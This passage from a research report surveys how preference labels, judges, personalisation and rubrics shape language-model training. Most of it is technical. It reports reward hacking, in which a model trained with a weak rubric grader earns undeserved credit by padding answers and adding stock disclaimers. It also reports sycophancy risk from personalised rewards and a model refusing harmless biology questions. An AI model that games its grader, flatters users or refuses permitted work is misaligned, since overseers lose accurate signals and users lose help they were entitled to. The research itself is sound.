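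The judges often disagreed about where the range ends. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges gave the same verdict about 72% of the time on average, compared with about 52% expected by chance. This is only moderate agreement (kappa = 0.42).

One disagreement about caution concerned a model's educational example of how a bank might assess loans. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the answer compliant, while o3 flagged it because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. A developer would teach different policies on warnings depending on which judge labeled the training data, even though the written rule was the same.

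### Newer models and revised rules

OpenAI's five models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. By February 2026 it had removed four of them from ChatGPT, and it scheduled the fifth, o3, for removal that August. The September 2025 edition of its Model Spec adopted the safe-completion style discussed earlier, which gives judges a reason to prefer the fuller answers on the self-defence question. Later revisions added guidance on delusions, on teenage users and, in August 2026, on questions with false or unsupported premises.

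To measure how well its models follow the document, OpenAI wrote 596 test prompts. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report these compliance rates:

| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance, though Guo and Wolfe note that some of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. The 2-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be due to chance, given the number of prompts. GPT-5 Thinking also graded all the answers, so its grades may be biased towards its own answers.

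These results don't contradict the stress test, because OpenAI's prompts are mostly simple everyday requests, not conflicts between values. The grader also received a short note with each prompt explaining what compliance meant in that case. Guo and Wolfe say the Model Spec should be enough in theory, but that the notes made grading more accurate. The grader therefore needed some interpretation of the Model Spec, despite its length, to apply it reliably.

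### Why the causes are hard to separate

Differences between companies' models can't be attributed to annotators' preferences alone, because the models also learned from different pretraining data, example answers and written rules, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences but not all. OpenAI's five models were meant to follow the same document and still diverged widely on more than 26,000 prompts, but they differed in size and training.

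Some differences do not come from how a company tuned the model. Claude 4 Opus refused many more biology questions than Claude 4 Sonnet, including a harmless request for a plan to study synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus. Someone who saw only the answers might have concluded that preference tuning made Opus more cautious.

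System prompts cause a similar problem. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt. Someone comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after the change would see a new tone, though OpenAI had announced no new training.

Written rules can also enter the preference data. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution both to rank responses and to produce training examples. Even if outsiders could show that these rankings made Claude more cautious, they would still need to know whether the caution came from the constitution or from how a judge applied it.

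GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* separates evidence about how models behave from evidence about the processes developers follow, and finds significant gaps in what is available. A company could isolate the effect of preference tuning by releasing copies of a model from before and after that stage, as the developers of Olmo 3 did. Others could then test both copies with the same system prompt and no separate filters. The company could also train two versions that differ only in their preference labels.

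## Tests of feedback that records more than a winner

Willingness-to-pay labels and mean-and-variance reward models capture some of the information that an ordinary preference label leaves out. Researchers have also tried to preserve disagreement among annotators, state the context they assumed, learn about the individual user, and write down the standard for a good answer.

### Keeping the split among annotators

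*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of functions that score one answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer that answer.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the cautious answer to the job question and 40% prefer the encouraging one. A single function that favours the cautious answer implies that everyone prefers it, which gives a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. Two functions, one favouring each answer, match this split when weighted 0.6 and 0.4, so the error is zero.

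Training needs several labels per pair but no record of who gave them. The researchers fit the first reward model to the vote shares, fit the next to the first one's errors, recalculate the weights, and repeat. They prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but that a set whose size is proportional to 1/ε can keep the average squared error below ε.

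They tested sets of up to eight models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Sets of two to four matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single function could, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

This test is easy to pass. The single function had to predict 0% or 100% for every pair, so if m is the share of annotators in the majority on a pair, its lowest possible squared error is (1 − m)². A prediction of an even split has an error of (m − 0.5)². The second error minus the first is m − 0.75, so predicting an even split on every pair has the lower average error whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average was 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2, so two exactly opposite functions with equal weights would have passed the test on both. The other two datasets, with averages of 76% and 84%, are better evidence, though one of them uses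 scores from models instead of people's votes. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model is also not limited to predicting 0% or 100%, and with a reward gap of 0.405 it predicts a 60/40 split.

The advantage of a set of reward functions comes when the developer later tunes a separate language model on each one. Tuning on a single reward with a small β would give nearly everyone the cautious answer, whereas separate models keep both answers available. The system still needs a way to choose between them, and Halpern and colleagues suggest showing the user several answers or a synthesis, picking the model that fits a preference the user has stated, or drawing a model at random according to the weights.

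The random draw serves individual users even less well than always giving the majority's answer. If 60% of users want the cautious answer, a system that gives it 60% of the time matches what the user wants in 52% of conversations (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% for a system that always gives the cautious answer.

Showing several answers works better. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that when a suitably trained model draws k answers independently, the user's favourite among them beats any rival model's single answer at least k/(k + 1) of the time. That is 67% for two answers and 75% for three, and no method can guarantee more in general. In the 60/40 case, a model trained with Nash learning gains nothing from extra draws because it gives the cautious answer every time. Two draws from a model that keeps the 60/40 split include the user's preferred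 answer 76% of the time, and showing one answer of each kind always includes it. The user must then read both and choose well, which someone who acts on impulse may not do.

Because the labels are anonymous, the vote shares don't show whether the people who favour caution about jobs also favour it about investments. Two perfectly calibrated sets could therefore give different investment advice to a user who asked for "the cautious model". On a related problem, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that pairing each label with another from the same person is enough for an approximate correction that brings DPO closer to maximising average reward.

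Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove functions that disagree with the population far more than necessary, with little loss of calibration. But this method filters out views for being unpopular rather than harmful, so a function that favors flattery will remain if most annotators like flattery.

The method still relies entirely on preferences. It is best suited to reflecting a range of views, and it gives each person a suitable answer only if the system can identify which model that person needs.

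### Stating the context with the pair

To deal with disagreement that comes from missing context, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the task into identifying the context and judging the answers given that context. The error in the predicted reward gap is then at most the sum of two parts:

error in judging the true context + difference between the predicted gaps for the true and assumed contexts

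Suppose the user is a single parent, for whom the cautious answer is actually 2 points better. The reward model would predict 1.5 points if it were given this fact. Instead it assumes that a partner's salary covers the rent, and predicts that the encouraging answer is 1 point better. Of the 3-point error, 2.5 points come from the wrong assumption and 0.5 would remain without it.

To test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two answers depends on the context. Some contexts are criteria, such as a request for a formal tone. Others are scenarios that describe the user's situation. The table shows how often each judge picked the intended answer:

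| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Same model, fine-tuned on such examples | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0–50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People, on 100 examples | – | 97.0% | 95.0% |

Models did worse with scenarios than with criteria. This matters because people asking about a job describe their savings and family rather than the criterion for a good answer. Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap, but the test examples came from the same generator as the training examples. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on another dataset, where different instructions call for different answers.

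GPT-4 wrote a likely context for each of 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena. With these contexts, the fine-tuned model's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%, which could be chance. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen, accuracy reached 90.9%. Those contexts partly give away the answer, but the gap suggests that guessing what a stranger had in mind is harder than judging the answers once the context is known.

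The models also sometimes failed to follow explicit context. GPT-4 Turbo still picked the answer people had originally preferred in 39% of the Arena pairs when told to favour bad answers. Newer judges may be more responsive. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) found that changing one criterion in a judge's instructions shifted its preference towards the targeted answer by an average of 4.58 in log-odds across 398 pairs, enough to turn even odds into about 98 to 1. Rewording alone produced a substantially smaller shift.

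Context-conditioned labels are still preferences, but each applies only under a stated condition. Their main purpose is to give each person a suitable answer. They can remove disagreement caused by missing facts, but not conflicts of value.

### Learning about the user

A personalised system tries to supply the missing context itself, by studying the user's past choices or by asking questions.

Pitis and colleagues used five invented user profiles to test how well a user's past choices help predict new ones. GPT-4 Turbo chose between answers as each user would, then wrote a description of the user from a sample of those choices. With these descriptions, the fine-tuned reward model correctly predicted 63.7% of new choices when the sample had 2 examples, 69.6% when it had 8 and 76.2% when it had 32. Its accuracy was 52.8% with no description and 80.3% with the true profile. Real users would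 probably require more examples, because their choices are less consistent than those of invented users.

A choice also gives little information about how strongly the person feels. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds, in theory and in simulations, that a model can't adapt to unfamiliar preferences from examples labeled only with the winner, but can if response times are added. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reports more success without response times. Its reward model's accuracy on chat prompts rose by 21.9% when the number of examples increased from one to 64. The first paper's simulations used a small model trained on artificial data, so the two results need not conflict.

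Asking questions avoids the need for a history. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Reasoning*, tested how well 21 models did this on ten sets of questions, from mathematics to social situations. Simulated users had hidden preferences about matters such as jargon, analogies and empathy. Each model answered once without asking anything, once after up to five turns of conversation, and once with the full list of preferences. The researchers converted the grades for how well each answer fitted the user into

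score = 100 × (after asking − generic) / (with full list − generic)

If a generic answer gets 3.0, an answer after questions 3.2, and an answer based on the full list 4.0, the score is 20, because the questions produced a fifth of the available improvement.

The score was negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and question set (29.0%), meaning that answers given after asking fitted the user worse, on average, than generic ones. The score exceeded 30 in only five combinations. The 29.0% is a share of averages, although Li and colleagues describe it as a share of personalisation attempts, and some of the negative averages were within a point or two of zero.

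The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But making them ask more helped only on social questions, and made answers fit preferences worse in mathematics and science. Accuracy also fell, from 65.2% for generic answers to 60.1% when models asked questions first. Models given the full list of preferences scored 61.8%, so most of the loss came from trying to satisfy the preferences rather than from asking about them.

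The job question is more like the social questions, where the results were better. On SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, only 4 of the 21 models had negative scores. The benchmark's account of what users want may also be inaccurate. A language model selected the preferences relevant to each question, and its selections matched the majority of three human annotators only 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask better questions.

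### Flattery and fixed limits

Personalised rewards are based on the preferences of the person who receives the answer, which are better evidence of what suits that person than a stranger's label. But people can like answers that are bad for them. For example, someone who has quit two jobs on impulse may consistently choose encouraging answers, and a system that learns this preference will encourage them to quit a third job.

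A system that adapts well to preferences can also adapt to harmful ones. The steerable reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning* followed reversed preferences with up to 89% accuracy, even when the examples favoured more harmful or dishonest answers. Li and colleagues did not test for sycophancy, and they warn that personalisation could be used to manipulate people.

Defenders of personalisation can reply that the developer should set limits first and adapt answers only within them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* makes the related point that one policy for everyone may be better where a shared notion of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes. Li and colleagues include such a limit in their definition of success, counting an answer's fit to the user only if the answer is correct.

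The limit has to be a condition every answer must meet, not just another term in the reward. Suppose a user's profile gives 3 extra points to answers that leave out the savings problem, and the developer subtracts 2 points for leaving it out. The misleading answer still scores 1 point higher. If the developer instead rules out every answer that omits the problem, the misleading answer can't be chosen, however strongly the user prefers it.

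This reply is convincing for individual answers that are false or dangerous, but less so for flattery that builds up over time. Each encouraging answer to the impulsive user could be accurate and within the rules while the answers together do harm. To prevent that, the system must sometimes set aside a known preference.

*PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark for this ability. It keeps a user's preference and request the same but changes the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one version and not the other. It also distinguishes replies that acknowledge setting the preference aside from replies that do it without comment. For the job question, a model might follow a user's preference for encouragement when they have a year's severance pay, but explain why it is being blunter when their plan depends on a doubtful investment. Someone must still decide which situations justify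 setting a preference aside, and the user's past choices cannot determine that.

### From a written principle to a training signal

A developer can also write down what a good answer should do. A constitution is a list of general principles, and a rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers, often written for one prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe rubrics as prompt-specific versions of a constitution's general criteria.

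The simplest way to turn a principle into a label is to show a judge the principle and two answers, and ask which follows it better. The result is an ordinary preference pair. But the judge may choose the cautious answer because it is clearer, in which case the pair teaches clarity under the name of caution. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) tries to prevent this in five steps:

1. A language model writes prompts on which the criterion might matter.
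2. Several models answer each prompt.
3. One judge scores the answers with the criterion in view, and another scores them without it.
4. A filter discards prompts on which the criterion makes too little difference.
5. A second check ranks pairs by how well the criterion explains which answer won.

Suppose the criterion is "mention serious risks early", and only one of two judges sees it. If the judge who doesn't see it gives both job answers 7, and the judge who does gives the cautious answer 8 and the encouraging one 5, the criterion probably explains the label. If both judges prefer the cautious answer by the same margin, something else explains it. The procedure records a reason for each choice, which ordinary labels lack.

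Rubrics can also replace pairs altogether. A grader, usually a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

reward = (weights of desired features present + weights of faults avoided) / total weight

A rubric for the job question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Encouraging answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the savings last six months without income | 5 | Met | Met |
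| Mentions the main risk in the first paragraph | 2 | Not penalised: met | Not met |
| Opens with support for the user's goal | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Such a reward needs no comparisons, so it is preference-based only if preferences shape the rubric, as they sometimes do. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which concerns multimodal generation, derives rubrics from preference pairs and discards or revises any that fail to reproduce the original label. This makes the reasons for a preference explicit, but it also keeps anything arbitrary in that preference.

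Rubrics are best suited to the aim of always giving an acceptable answer, because they can require particular facts and forbid particular faults. *ARES* (2026) points out that a rubric for a health question can grade accuracy, risk disclosure and clarity separately, which a single verdict cannot do.

### What happened when models trained on rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on open-ended medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, then checked the results using three leading models from different companies.

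With the weak grader, the model increasingly earned credit it did not deserve. Among medical criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The mistakes were of similar kinds, such as accepting an answer that covered only half of a two-part criterion.

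Some problems remained even with a better grader. The three checkers preferred the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts when they compared medical answers using the rubrics. But they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

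Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were lopsided. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to checking that claims were true or that faults were absent. A model can meet many of the content criteria by writing more, and safety criteria by adding standard disclaimers. Training with a rubric for the job question that lists many risks to mention could therefore make a model habitually cautious, even if the rubric's author wanted caution only where the stakes were high.

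The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the researchers did not retrain the model with better-balanced rubrics. Language models also made all the overall judgements, and people might mind the extra length less. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving until the end of training. But HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what answers contain, so it may share the same bias.

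Scores can improve without answers getting longer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small test in which experts had written or checked about seven criteria for each prompt. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while answers became a third shorter. The improvement is modest, and the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best version of the model. Still, the two results together suggest that rubric quality matters a great deal.

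### Where the choice of framing returns

Whoever sets the weights decides which answer wins, as with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Swapping the weights of 2 and 3 in the job rubric would put the cautious answer ahead without changing any grade.

Giving every criterion in a rubric equal weight is not neutral either. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores the right one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sets weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. It also tries giving a judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating out of ten, which leaves the weighting to the judge.

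In *AMoPO*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) base each criterion's weight on how confidently the model being trained predicts the answers under that criterion. They report better benchmark results than earlier methods. But confidence is a strange measure of a criterion's importance in advice, since a model may predict supportive wording more confidently than sound judgments about a person's finances.

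The wording of a criterion can matter too. In a short pilot, *RubricOpt* (2026) attached either a criterion about reasoning or one about clarity to the same training pairs, then tested the resulting models without any criterion. The model trained with the reasoning criterion solved 70.8% of a set of reasoning problems, and the one trained with the clarity criterion solved 68.6%. The difference is small, and ordinary DPO also reached 70.8%. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that reordering or paraphrasing a rubric shifted the scores from some grading methods, though fixing the rubric's interpretation in advance made the scores steadier.

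A developer could instead leave framing out of the rubric and require only that the answer states the savings limit and does not mislead. The cautious and encouraging answers would then earn the same reward. Under the formula for the ideal tuned model, answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, so whoever wrote the supervised fine-tuning examples would decide the framing.

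Even this depends on the grader. Suppose the savings criterion carries half the total weight, and the grader's chance of overlooking the savings warning is 4 percentage points higher when the warning comes late in an answer. The encouraging answer, which gives the warning late, then earns 0.02 less on average. With β = 0.02 and a reference model that gives the two answers equally often, the ideal tuned model gives the cautious answer 73% of the time, although nobody asked for more caution.
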